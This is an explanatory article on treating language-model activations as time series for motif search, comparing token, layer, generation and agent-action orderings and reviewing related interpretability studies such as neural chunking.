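# Which axis counts as time when neural network activations are treated as time series

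## What does motif search look for, and what orderings do activations offer?

Motif discovery is a branch of data mining that looks for recurring stretches in a time series without needing a description of them in advance. A time series is a list of values in a fixed order, such as hourly temperatures or the voltages in a heart recording. The first motif discovery algorithm dates from 2002, and researchers have since applied the idea to seismometer readings, factory sensors, motion capture and pop songs. In *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, Yeh (2018) gives the usual reason for the search, which is that some mechanism probably keeps producing a well-conserved pattern.

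The same reasoning makes the method attractive for studying neural networks. As a language model processes a text, it produces large tables of intermediate numbers called activations, and a stretch of activations that recurs might mark a computation the network repeats. But activations have no timestamps. They can be ordered by position in the text, by depth in the network, and, if the model is writing or acting, by step in that process. The researcher has to choose which ordering to treat as time.

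*Motiflets* (Schäfer and Leser, 2022) defines a time series as real values ordered along some dimension, of which time is only the most important case. Yeh's thesis contains an example without time. Yeh turned a chimpanzee's Y chromosome into a curve that rises by two for each A in the DNA and by one for each G, and falls by one for each C and by two for each T. A motif search on that curve found two long, nearly identical stretches, which Yeh took to be copies of an amplicon, a repeat unit that makes up much of that chromosome. Position along the molecule worked well as the time axis because a repeated stretch of DNA is real and has a known cause. It is less obvious whether position in a text or depth in a network works as well.

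### The search by hand

Take the series 0, 2, 0, 5, 1, 3, 1, 7. A window is a run of m consecutive values, and with m = 3 a series of eight values yields 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 windows. The search compares these windows in pairs by Euclidean distance: subtract one window from the other position by position, square the differences, add them and take the root. It skips pairs that overlap, since windows that share values resemble each other for that reason alone (a trivial match). For each window it then keeps the distance to the nearest window that remains:

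P(i) = min d(i, j) over all j with |i − j| ≥ m

The list of these nearest distances is the matrix profile. Its lowest points mark the motif, the stretch of the series that repeats most closely.

| Window | Nearest non-overlapping window | Raw distance | Distance after z-normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | 1.73 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (3, 1, 7) | 2.45 | 0.13 |
| (0, 5, 1) | (3, 1, 7) | 7.81 | 3.12 |
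| (5, 1, 3) | (0, 2, 0) | 5.92 | 3.35 |
| (1, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 1.73 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 7) | (2, 0, 5) | 2.45 | 0.13 |

On the raw values, (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) are the closest pair, but they lie √3 ≈ 1.73 apart because every value in the later window is one higher. Most motif searches would treat them as identical, because they z-normalise each window before measuring distance, subtracting the window's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. Both windows then become (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), and the distance between them is zero. Z-normalising also reduces the distance between (2, 0, 5) and (3, 1, 7) from 2.45 to 0.13, even though the later window has a wider range as well as higher values.

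So normalisation decides what counts as "the same". Ranade (2026), in *Panache*, gives the identity behind this:

d² = 2m(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two windows. It depends only on their shape, not on their level or amplitude, so (0, 200, 0) matches (0, 2, 0) perfectly. This suits a cardiologist when a slipped electrode has shifted the whole trace, but it is the wrong choice wherever the level itself carries the information. A flat window has a standard deviation of zero, so the search has to ignore it. Very short windows lose almost all their detail, so with m = 2, every window that is not flat becomes either "up" or "down".

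The window length matters just as much. Ranade points out that a motif is undefined until someone picks a duration. With m = 4, the toy series has only one pair of non-overlapping windows, its first and second halves, which lie 0.14 apart after z-normalisation. The short peak that looked like the motif at m = 3 is now part of a longer one. A pan matrix profile handles this by stacking the profiles for a range of lengths. The overlap rule is a convention too. *MOMENTI* (Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri, 2025) bars only windows that start within half a window length of each other. Under that rule, (0, 5, 1) would match (0, 2, 0) at a distance of 0.33, even though the two windows overlap by one value.

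Computing time rarely limits motif search on activations. Yeh describes a boiler that reports its pressure once a minute for a year. Naively comparing every pair of week-long windows would take about 133 billion distance computations, or 154 days, and the matrix profile algorithms cut the time to 1.2 hours. A text of a few thousand tokens gives a much shorter series than the boiler does.

The best-conserved pattern need not be the interesting one. *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series* (Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heart recording that contains a repeated calibration signal from the machine. The signal is a real pattern and may repeat more exactly than any heartbeat, so a search can report it first. Many things could produce similar patterns in activations, including repeated phrases in the text.

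### Four series from one model

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Writing h(t, l) for the residual stream at token t after layer l:

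h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

A forward pass, one run of the model over a text, produces a grid with tokens along one side, layers along the other and a long vector in each cell. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) note in *Transformer Dynamics* that transformers lack the built-in dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. To get a time series, a researcher has to choose a path through the grid.

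The token axis orders one layer's activations by their position in a given text: h(1, l), h(2, l), h(3, l) and so on. A motif here is a run of tokens over which the layer passes through much the same states as in an earlier run.

The layer axis keeps the token fixed and follows its vector through the layers, from h(t, 1) to h(t, 2) and on to the last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts treat the residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves across layers. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) calls the vectors from successive layers a temporal signal and applies a Fourier transform to them. A motif on this axis would be a stretch of layers that moves the vector in the same way as another stretch.

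The generation axis also keeps the layer fixed, but the model writes the tokens itself. It adds each token to its input before producing the next, so each output affects the rest of the series, unlike when the model reads a finished book. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this the horizontal trajectory and the path through the layers the vertical one. They point out that every layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the vector changes at each step of the vertical path, which bears directly on whether depth can serve as time. Researchers can also coarsen the generation axis by taking one vector per sentence.

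The action axis applies to agents, which are models that call tools, read the results and act again. Its unit is one step in an episode. A step may cover hundreds of tokens, so the researcher must first condense it into one vector or a label such as "search" or "edit file".

These series differ greatly in length. A model with 28 layers gives 28 points on the layer axis and, with m = 5, only 190 pairs of non-overlapping windows. A text of 3,000 tokens gives about 4.5 million pairs on the token axis. A search over layers therefore has few pairs to compare within one series and usually has to compare the series of many tokens.

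### When every point is a vector

Each point in a series of activations is a vector, rather than a single number as in the toy series. The window distance can be computed in every coordinate and the results added up, but Yeh shows that this can fail badly. Two series contained the same 30-point pattern at the same two places, and a search over both found the pattern easily. The search still worked after Yeh added a random walk as a third series, but with eight random walks added, it did about as well as chance. The search also failed on a 38-dimensional motion recording of a boxer, where the closest pair of windows over all dimensions matched an uppercut with a block.

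The solution is to let a motif span only some of the coordinates. Ceccarello and colleagues define the distance between two windows as the sum of the d smallest coordinate distances. A set of 1,000 coordinates has 2^1000 subsets, too many to try one by one. For each pair of windows, Yeh's algorithm instead sorts the coordinate distances and adds them up from the smallest, which gives the best subset of each size in a single pass. Yeh then chooses the size whose motif compresses the data most. On artificial data this almost always recovered a four-dimensional motif, even among 256 irrelevant dimensions.

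However, Schäfer (2024) warns in *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* that noise tends to resemble itself, so a search that can choose its own coordinates may pick ones where nothing happens. On a 14-channel recording of film music, the multidimensional matrix profile returned a quiet passage, which appeared as two nearly straight lines in the loudness channel. Schäfer's own algorithm chooses the coordinates separately for each candidate motif, together with its nearest matches, and found all four occurrences of the theme.

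A music channel or a boxer's elbow means something by itself, but a single coordinate of the residual stream may not. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* summarises, a model stores high-level concepts as directions in the space. A direction can combine hundreds of coordinates, so a search that selects individual coordinates may miss it. Z-normalising each coordinate has a related flaw, because rotating the whole space changes the normalised distances but not the raw ones. Still, single coordinates are not meaningless. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual units of the residual stream change smoothly from layer to layer, and there would be little reason to expect this if the coordinates were wholly arbitrary.

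Distances also become less informative as vectors gain dimensions. Two random vectors of three independent standard normal numbers lie about 2.3 apart, with a typical deviation of about 1. With 1,000 numbers they lie about 44.7 apart, but the typical deviation is still about 1, so the nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally distant. Activations are far from random, which helps, but they are also anisotropic, meaning that they crowd together in a region well away from the origin. In GPT-2, the distance from the origin to the centre of this cloud goes from 35 to 379 across the layers, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). By the last layer, the average vector of a token type lies only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. This affects cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors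 point the same way and has a maximum of 1. If two vectors deviated from the centre by that much, in directions at right angles to each other and to the centre itself, their cosine similarity would be 1/(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92, even though they had only the offset in common.

The strength of the effect depends on the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, and about 0.8 in Pythia. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore ordinary in Pythia but would be striking in Llama or Mistral. The extreme case is Mamba, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), its final states for ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999. When the network's token outputs were averaged for each of the same sentences, the resulting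 vectors had a mean cosine of 0.453, so the effect also depends on which vector is recorded.

Averaging token vectors to represent a sentence or an agent's step as one vector can distort comparisons. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves that when the vectors share an offset, the cosine similarity between averages rises with the number of tokens averaged, whatever the tokens are, so two long steps will look more alike than two short ones.

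Subtracting the overall mean before comparing vectors removes much of the shared offset. Z-normalising every coordinate within each window also removes it, but discards the window's average state and the size of its movements, and the size may be what matters. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how far hidden states move from token to token and from layer to layer to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The prediction worked on reasoning models with Euclidean distance, but was generally much weaker with cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. The cosine version across tokens often fell below chance on the Qwen3 models. Some other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed no such gap between the two distances. Whether two windows of activations count as the same depends on what the investigator means to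 ignore, as it does for the toy series (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1), and no general answer exists for activations.

Many researchers reduce the data before they search. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and keeping only the first turns the series into a single curve that an ordinary motif search can handle. Ceccarello and colleagues object that this assumes every dimension is relevant, and that even a few noisy ones can leave the curve with little information. A direction with large variance also isn't necessarily important. A preliminary post, *the residual stream has a geometry of time 1*, suggests that information lasting over many tokens sits in a small subspace. If so, keeping this subspace will show slow changes of context, while dropping it will show faster, more local processing.

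The other method is to turn the numbers into symbols. SAX, the standard method for ordinary series, averages the values over short segments and assigns each average a letter, so motif search becomes a search for repeated strings. With activations, a researcher can group similar vectors into clusters and write down the cluster labels in order. Repeats are then easy to count and read. But nearly identical vectors get different labels when a cluster boundary separates them, and all vectors within a cluster count as equal, even quite different ones. The number of clusters now determines how similar vectors must be to match, as the distance did before.

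### What researchers have run on language models so far

As of December 2026, no known study computes a matrix profile directly on a language model's activations. The evidence on recurring computation comes from related methods, which differ from motif search in ways that affect what they can show.

The closest related method is the recurrence plot, which Jaca and colleagues apply to the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it writes. They compare every state with every other and put a dot at (i, j) wherever the distance falls below a threshold ε. Although this compares single points rather than windows, a recurring stretch still appears as a diagonal line of dots. If the distance is Euclidean, a line of m dots means that two windows of length m are at most ε√m apart in raw distance. The method's weakness is its dependence on a threshold. Yeh shows that for two halves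 of the same ten-day recording of data centre chillers, one threshold returned no matches in the first half and 108 in the second. Jaca and colleagues address this by fixing the share of dots in the plot, which then determines ε. A matrix profile needs no threshold because it only finds the nearest window to each window.

Other studies build similar plots from different material. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model's predictions at each point in a text, as vectors of log-probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the output of the computation, not its intermediate stages. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) uses data even further removed from the activations. It cuts the text that models wrote over long runs into chunks of 1,000 characters and passes each chunk through a separate embedding model, so a recurrence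 means that the text has returned to similar subject matter. It also requires a minimum separation between the chunks it compares. This safeguard, known in the study of dynamical systems as a Theiler window, serves the same purpose as the overlap rule in motif search.

*Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, an informal forum post, comes closest in form to a matrix profile. It records the state at layer 27 every 50 tokens while a 7-billion-parameter model repairs a faulty program, then keeps each state's highest cosine similarity to any earlier state. This amounts to a matrix profile with a one-point window and comparisons only to earlier points.

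In any of these methods, cosine and Euclidean distances between single states detect only a return to the same region of the space. If a model repeats a sequence of changes from a different starting point, as the toy series does when 0, 2, 0 comes back as 1, 3, 1, a recurrence plot may not show the repetition.

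## What must an ordering supply before it can serve as time?

Two matching stretches of a series guarantee that the system did the same thing twice only if the system is autonomous, meaning that its next state depends on its present state alone and the rule never changes. For example, starting from 1, the rule "double the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 7" gives 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Once the 1 returns, 2 and 4 have to follow, because the same rule acts on the same number.

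Now suppose the rule doubles at odd steps and adds 3 at even steps, again keeping the remainder. The series becomes 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1. The value 5 appears twice, but it leads to 3 the first time and to 1 the second. A system whose rule depends on the step number is called non-autonomous. Adding the step number to the state would make the rule formally constant, but then no state could recur, because the step number never repeats.

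### What a match has to rest on

Activations come from a messier system than either of these. For "the same pattern later" to mean "the same computation again", six conditions should hold, at least roughly:

- Earlier points influence later ones.
- The update rule is the same at each step.
- The recorded vector holds enough of the system's state to determine what follows.
- Values at different steps are comparable.
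- The steps are of similar size.
- The series is long enough to contain repeats.

A motif can be real even when the ordering fails these conditions. They matter for the stronger claim that a process ran again. Yeh's chromosome curve fails most of them, since no letter of DNA causes the next, but it still contained a genuine repeat. That repeat was copied DNA, and no process ran along the molecule.

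The condition about the recorded vector is easy to miss. A photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not its velocity, so the pendulum could be swinging either way. Two photographs in quick succession show which. Takens' embedding theorem states that, under suitable conditions, delayed measurements of part of a system are enough to reconstruct its attractor, the set of states it settles into. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this theorem to study single-layer transformers. A window of m values is a set of delayed measurements, which is a good reason to compare windows rather than single points. However, the standard theorem covers autonomous systems, which receive no outside input, and a network reading a text keeps receiving new words.

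An ordering must also supply comparable values and a consistent step size. A thermometer that switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit halfway through a recording would create false matches and hide real ones. If a gesture takes 10 frames of film the first time and 40 the second, a search with a fixed window length will not match the two.

### Depth and generation as maps

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes two of the candidate orderings as explicit maps. The map for depth is

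x(l + 1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

Here x(l) is the whole row of the grid at depth l: the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens, not just one. The function f_l contains the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, and its subscript shows that each layer has its own. The map for generation is

y(n + 1) ~ softmax(z(s(n)) / T), then s(n + 1) = (s(n), y(n + 1))

The context s(n) is the text so far. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and z is the list of these scores. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the sampling temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. The model draws a token y(n + 1) from these probabilities, appends it to the context and starts again. Each generation step includes a full run of the depth map.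 Farid also treats training as a dynamical system, with the optimiser's updates to the weights as its steps.

Farid has reservations about both maps. Depth is non-autonomous because every layer has its own weights. It is also short, 6 to about 100 steps, so concepts for long-run behaviour, such as attractors, need finite-time substitutes.

Generation follows a constant rule because the weights stay fixed while the model writes. But its state is the whole context, which gains a token at every step and so never returns to an earlier value. As with the step number, the rule is constant only for a state that cannot recur. When Farid measures how models escape from repetition loops, only the recent text repeats, while the full state keeps growing. Jaca and colleagues avoid this growth by defining the state as a fixed-length window that drops its oldest vector whenever it gains a new one. This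 state could in principle recur, but only if every vector in the window repeated. Their recurrence plots track only the newest token's vector, a small part of that state.

When tokens are sampled at a temperature above zero, the same context can produce different tokens, so two matching states can have different futures even though the probabilities of those futures are the same. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, removes this randomness.

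### Which activations can affect which

The token axis has no map in Farid's scheme, and the wiring of the transformer explains why it is an awkward candidate. To compute h(t, l), attention forms a query from h(t, l − 1) and compares it with keys formed from the layer l − 1 vectors of tokens 1 to t. It then adds a weighted average of values formed from those same vectors. A mask blocks all later tokens, which is what makes the transformer causal, and the feed-forward network works on position t alone. Together these steps give the dependency rule:

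h(t, l) = G_l(h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1))

The model computes h(t, l) only from h(s, l − 1) for all s ≤ t. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) treats this as a weakness of the design, because a token cannot use the higher-level representations of earlier tokens even though the model has already computed them.

Applying the rule repeatedly shows that, within a given text, cell h(s, k) can influence cell h(t, l) only if s ≤ t and k < l. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of cells have no before and after. For example, token 5 at layer 3 cannot affect token 6 at layer 2 because it is in a later layer, and token 6 cannot affect token 5 because it comes later in the text. The machine can fill the grid layer by layer for all tokens at once, as it usually does with a prompt, or finish each token before starting the next, as it must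 when generating text. Both schedules give the same numbers apart from rounding, so the order of computation does not determine which of the two cells comes first.

The rule also means that h(t, l) never directly affects h(t + 1, l). If an experimenter overwrote h(5, 3) while the model read a fixed text, h(6, 3) would not change, though h(6, 4) might. Neighbouring vectors at one layer resemble each other because they share causes. For example, h(5, 3) and h(6, 3) both depend on the lower-layer vectors of tokens 1 to 5. For a given text, a last-layer vector h(t, L), where L is the number of layers, does not affect any other vector in any layer.

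When a model generates text, information can travel from the last layer back to the bottom of the next column by one path. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) traces it through the output probabilities and the chosen token. The token carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, about 17 for 100,000 tokens, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. So during generation h(t, l) can affect h(t + 1, l), but only by helping to decide which token comes next.

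### What a recurrent network has that a transformer lacks

A recurrent network, the older design for text and other sequences, updates one hidden state as it reads:

h(t + 1) = f(h(t), u(t + 1))

Here u is the input at each step, f has the same weights throughout, and each state feeds directly into the next. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Recurrent Transformer* that information in a classical recurrent network gets from position i to position j only through the j − i steps between them. The state has a fixed size. It contains everything the network keeps from the past, so if two states match and the same inputs follow, everything afterwards matches too.

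The proviso about inputs matters because the same weights can produce different dynamics under different inputs. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) defines a fixed point only for a given input, as a state that the update leaves unchanged. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) gives an example from a network trained on 15 tasks. In a memory task, when an input called the fixation signal was 0, the network's state collapsed to a single point from different starting positions, and the stimulus was lost. With the same weights and the signal near 1, the states settled on a ring, and the position on the ring preserved the stimulus.

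Such rings are the standard example of recurring computation in this field. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that networks trained on many tasks reuse attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, and that several memory tasks can share one ring. Their "dynamical motif" is a piece of the update rule's behaviour, whereas a motif in data mining is a recurring stretch of a series. A reused ring should produce such recurring stretches in the recording, but finding the ring usually takes a detailed analysis of each task and each phase of its input.

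Networks with different wiring can produce identical recordings. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares two small linear networks that follow exactly the same trajectory from a chosen start, although only one has a connection from unit y to unit x. If y starts at zero and stays there, the connection carries no signal, and a motif search on the recordings would report a perfect match. Only a disturbance to y distinguishes the networks, because it reaches x only in the network with the connection.

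Tirosh and colleagues show how much the missing link can matter in a transformer. They trained two-layer models to track the result of successive shuffles of five objects, a task that needs more sequential steps as the sequence grows. Even with eight times the usual training, the standard transformer solved only sequences of up to 6 shuffles and was at chance from 12 on. A version that fed its output probabilities into the next position, and was trained one step at a time, solved every length up to 16, the longest in training.

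Oncescu and colleagues restore the link inside each layer by having later tokens attend to keys and values formed from the layer's output instead of its input, so h(t, l) does feed h(t + 1, l). A 6-layer version with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 2.86 on web text, compared with 2.892 for the best standard transformer they trained, which had 24 layers. The token axis of such a model would have the direct influence that it lacks in a standard transformer, so whether an axis can serve as time depends on the architecture.

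### A rule that changes with depth

Each state on the layer axis influences the next, unlike on the token axis, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. But the update rule changes along the layer axis, since an ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. Theorists often assume a fixed rule instead. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves that a stack of N layers approaches a smooth flow as N grows, but the proof gives every layer the same function f and a step of exactly 1/N, neither of which holds in ordinary transformers. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) likewise obtains an autonomous system by making the weights identical in all layers.

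According to *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues, 2026), theorists have usually assumed fixed weights when deriving the well-known result that tokens cluster with depth. Massucco and colleagues let the weights vary across layers. In their simulations, the tokens relaxed into a stationary arrangement when the weights settled, but not when the weights kept oscillating. Theorems about autonomous systems, which correspond to fixed weights, are therefore a poor guide to what should recur across layers.

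In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured how much is lost by assuming that the rule is constant. They followed one token at a time through the layers, treated the attention update as an outside input, and fitted an approximate rule that predicts the next layer's state from the current one. They fitted it once to transitions pooled from all depths and once to each layer separately.

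| Model | Relative error, one pooled rule | Relative error, a rule per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Fitting a separate rule for each layer reduced the error by 39%, 22% and 16% compared with the pooled rule. The fitted rules for adjacent layers also differed by 3 to 12 times as much as two fits to different samples from the same layer. The pooled rule was still fairly useful, particularly on Qwen, so the layers may have much in common. Measurements of how layers influence one another provide more direct evidence about that.

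Dhor and Chen's set-up also shows that one token's vector determines little of what attention adds at the next step. At mid-depth, a compressed version of the vector explained only 8% to 22% of the variation in the attention update. Most of the update comes from elsewhere, chiefly the other tokens. Farid's x(l) includes every token, so it does determine x(l + 1) once the layer is known. A search over single-token trajectories has a more manageable series to work with, but that series lacks the information needed to fully determine the next state.

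### Comparable values and equal steps

Vectors from different layers share coordinates but differ in scale, so one layer is not a constant unit of change. Dhor and Chen found that the length of the residual-stream vector grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers they analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma and 4.4 in Qwen. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this growth makes it harder for later layers to change the vector much. An update of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 100 by only 3 degrees.

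Rescaling every vector to the same length helps, but layers also differ in how they process the stream. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model normalises the vector and multiplies its coordinates by learned weights. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that across 16 pre-trained models these weights grow and change direction steadily from layer to layer, with about 99% of dimensions following a single shared trajectory. The weights therefore encode depth, and layers 5 and 25 would scale even identical vectors differently before processing them.

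Residual addition also makes states at different layers similar, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, which is 1 if every layer holds the same representation and L if all L layers are unrelated. They prove that even when the updates are unrelated, the accumulated states score only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored 20% to 44% below this reference. A search over h(t, l) would therefore find similar states throughout the stack even if no layer repeated another's work. Searching the updates, h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1), avoids the similarity caused by accumulation.

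Along the token axis the layer stays fixed, so the coordinates and the weights that read them do too, but the statistics drift. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of two language models on ordinary text and found that their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rose steadily with position. The correlation between a vector and its predecessors also depended on position. A stationary surrogate of the same data showed almost none of either effect. Up to 80% of a vector's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 tokens' vectors. A distance that counts as close near the start of a text may therefore not mean the same thing a thousand tokens later, and much of any vector reflects the accumulated context rather than the current word.

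Length is the simplest condition to check, and the layer axis is much too short to meet it. The smallest model that Gahtan and colleagues measured has six layers, which gives only one pair of non-overlapping three-layer windows.

In an agent's episode, the state also includes the environment, because when the agent edits a file, the edit affects what later steps find there. The activations, however, contain only what the agent has read of that environment. If an agent runs the same test before and after a repair, the action label is the same both times, but the test fails the first time and passes the second.

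### The four axes compared

The scores below are for an ordinary transformer, with one vector or label recorded at each step.

| Condition | Token axis | Layer axis | Generation axis | Action axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier points influence later ones | No: vectors at one layer only share causes in lower layers | Yes: each layer adds to the vector it receives | Weakly: only through the chosen token, about 17 bits | Yes: through the context and through changes to the environment |
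| Same update rule at each step | Mostly: the weights are the same, but each token reads a longer context | No: every layer has its own weights | Yes: the weights and the sampling rule stay fixed | Partly: the model stays fixed, but tools and websites may change |
| Recorded vector holds enough of the state | No: it lacks the next word and most of the context | Partly: it lacks the other tokens, which enter through attention | No: the state is the whole context | No: a label or average omits most of the context and the environment |
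| Values are comparable | Mostly: the coordinates are the same, but statistics drift with position | Poorly: vector length and reading weights change with depth | Mostly: the coordinates are the same, but the context keeps growing | Depends on the summary: averages over long and short steps differ |
| Steps are of similar size | Partly: always one token, but a comma adds less than a name | No: later layers tend to turn the vector less | Partly: tokens are uniform units, sentences are not | No: a step may cover a few tokens or hundreds |
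| Long enough for repeats | Yes: often thousands of points | No: 6 to about 100 points | Usually: long answers give thousands of points | Varies: short episodes need pooling |

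## What recurs along token position, and how much of it is the text?

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a motif search along the token axis. It builds on the psychological idea of chunking, which is that people make sense of a stream of sights or sounds by picking out pieces that recur, as a listener picks words out of speech. Wu and colleagues looked for such pieces, or chunks, in the activity of neural networks.

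The reflection hypothesis, which holds that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data, motivated the search for recurring chunks in that activity. It is a good reason to search, but if it holds, the results are harder to interpret, because a chunk may recur only because the text does.

### Chunks in a small network

For networks with few neurons, Wu and colleagues use discrete sequence chunking. The method sorts each neuron's values into a few numbered clusters, then writes the cluster numbers of all the neurons side by side, which gives one string per step. With two neurons and two clusters each, a recording might become:

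00, 01, 10, 11, 00, 00, 01, 10, 11, 00

The method then counts how often each string follows another and joins frequent pairs into longer units, much as text compression does. Here 10 follows 01 twice and 11 follows 10 twice, so repeated merging turns 01, 10, 11 into a single chunk. The method treats the most common string, 00, as background and never merges it. Because the order of the states matters, the resulting chunk is a motif in the data-mining sense.

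Wu and colleagues tried this on a recurrent network with 12 hidden neurons, trained to predict the next letter in a sequence in which runs of 1 to 20 Es separated repeats of ABCD. In the trained network, A, B, C and D each had its own single string (A was 221103343111), and a lookup table from strings to letters decoded the test sequence perfectly. E had many strings, which make up 12 of the 16 in the sample the paper prints. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra strings distinguish Es in different contexts. Some could also come from the clustering, since 032010212204 and 032010212202 differ in only one neuron and may represent almost the same state on either side of a cluster boundary.

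In another test, they averaged the activity across all the four-step stretches where ABCD occurred and slid this template along the recording. A distance threshold was enough to pick out the occurrences, even when the background was a random mixture of E, F and G. This resembles a motif search with m = 4, except that the researchers already knew where the pattern was.

In the most telling comparison, Wu and colleagues tested trained and untrained networks on sequences built from the words CDAB, AB and ABCD, again placed among Es. The letters AB lead to C inside ABCD but to E when they stand alone, so a network needs different states for the same letters to predict well. Over ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct states and a larger set of chunks, but the untrained networks' activity was more regular and could be cut into fewer pieces. The untrained networks had random weights and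 had learned nothing about the words, so their recurring stretches of activity must have come from the input letters.

### From stretches to single vectors

Discrete sequence chunking doesn't carry over to large models. Clustering thousands of neurons one by one takes a lot of computation, and with 4,096 digits per string, hardly any state would repeat exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore use two other methods on language models.

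Population averaging needs a known word, such as "cheese". It collects the activation vectors at every place where the word ends, averages them, and keeps the neurons that stay within a set tolerance of the average. A new vector counts as another occurrence if

‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where C is the set of neurons kept, h̄_C is their average activity, d is the number of neurons in the layer and Δ is the largest deviation in the training text. The researchers tried 40 tolerances and kept the one that best separated the word from the rest of that text.

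On LLaMA-3-8B, this detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in every layer with few false alarms. It also did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The researchers repeated the test with the 100 most common English words and on three other models, T5, RWKV and Mamba. Words with a specific meaning were easier to detect than prepositions, perhaps because a model represents a preposition differently in each context.

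The test was not very demanding, though, because the training and test passages for the three food words are both short essays praising cheesecake, and both contain a sentence that begins "Every bite of cheesecake reminds us".

Wu and colleagues tested story structure using 20 stories with the same plot, in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts, and 13 stories that broke the pattern. The average state at the ends of sentences then distinguished 18 new stories with the plot from 15 without it. This result can separate the plot from the vocabulary only if the comparison stories use the same food words in a different order.

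Their other method, unsupervised chunk discovery, learns a dictionary of 2,000 vectors for each layer without labels, so that every activation has a high cosine similarity to its nearest entry. Wu and colleagues trained it on LLaMA-3's activations for the text of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some entries matched commas or adjectives in the early layers, and others followed grammatical classes such as possessives. The entries fit the activations only loosely. At layer 10, the similarity between an activation and its nearest entry was typically about 0.5, so the entry's direction accounts for only about a quarter of the activation's squared length.

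Neither of these methods uses order, so shuffling the recorded vectors, while keeping each with its word label, would leave every average and dictionary entry unchanged. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, lists chunks of several tokens as future work for the unsupervised method. The evidence for recurring sequences of states therefore comes from small recurrent networks, while the results on language models concern single states that recur.

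### Does the text repeat, or the procedure?

Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token. In a model like LLaMA-3, a motif in the series of these vectors is a repeated phrase. Wu and colleagues note that this is why word detection is usually perfect at this stage. Each layer then adds to the vectors, so a repeated phrase can still produce similar states in much later layers. A motif at layer 15 could therefore reflect either a repeated procedure in the network or just repeated text.

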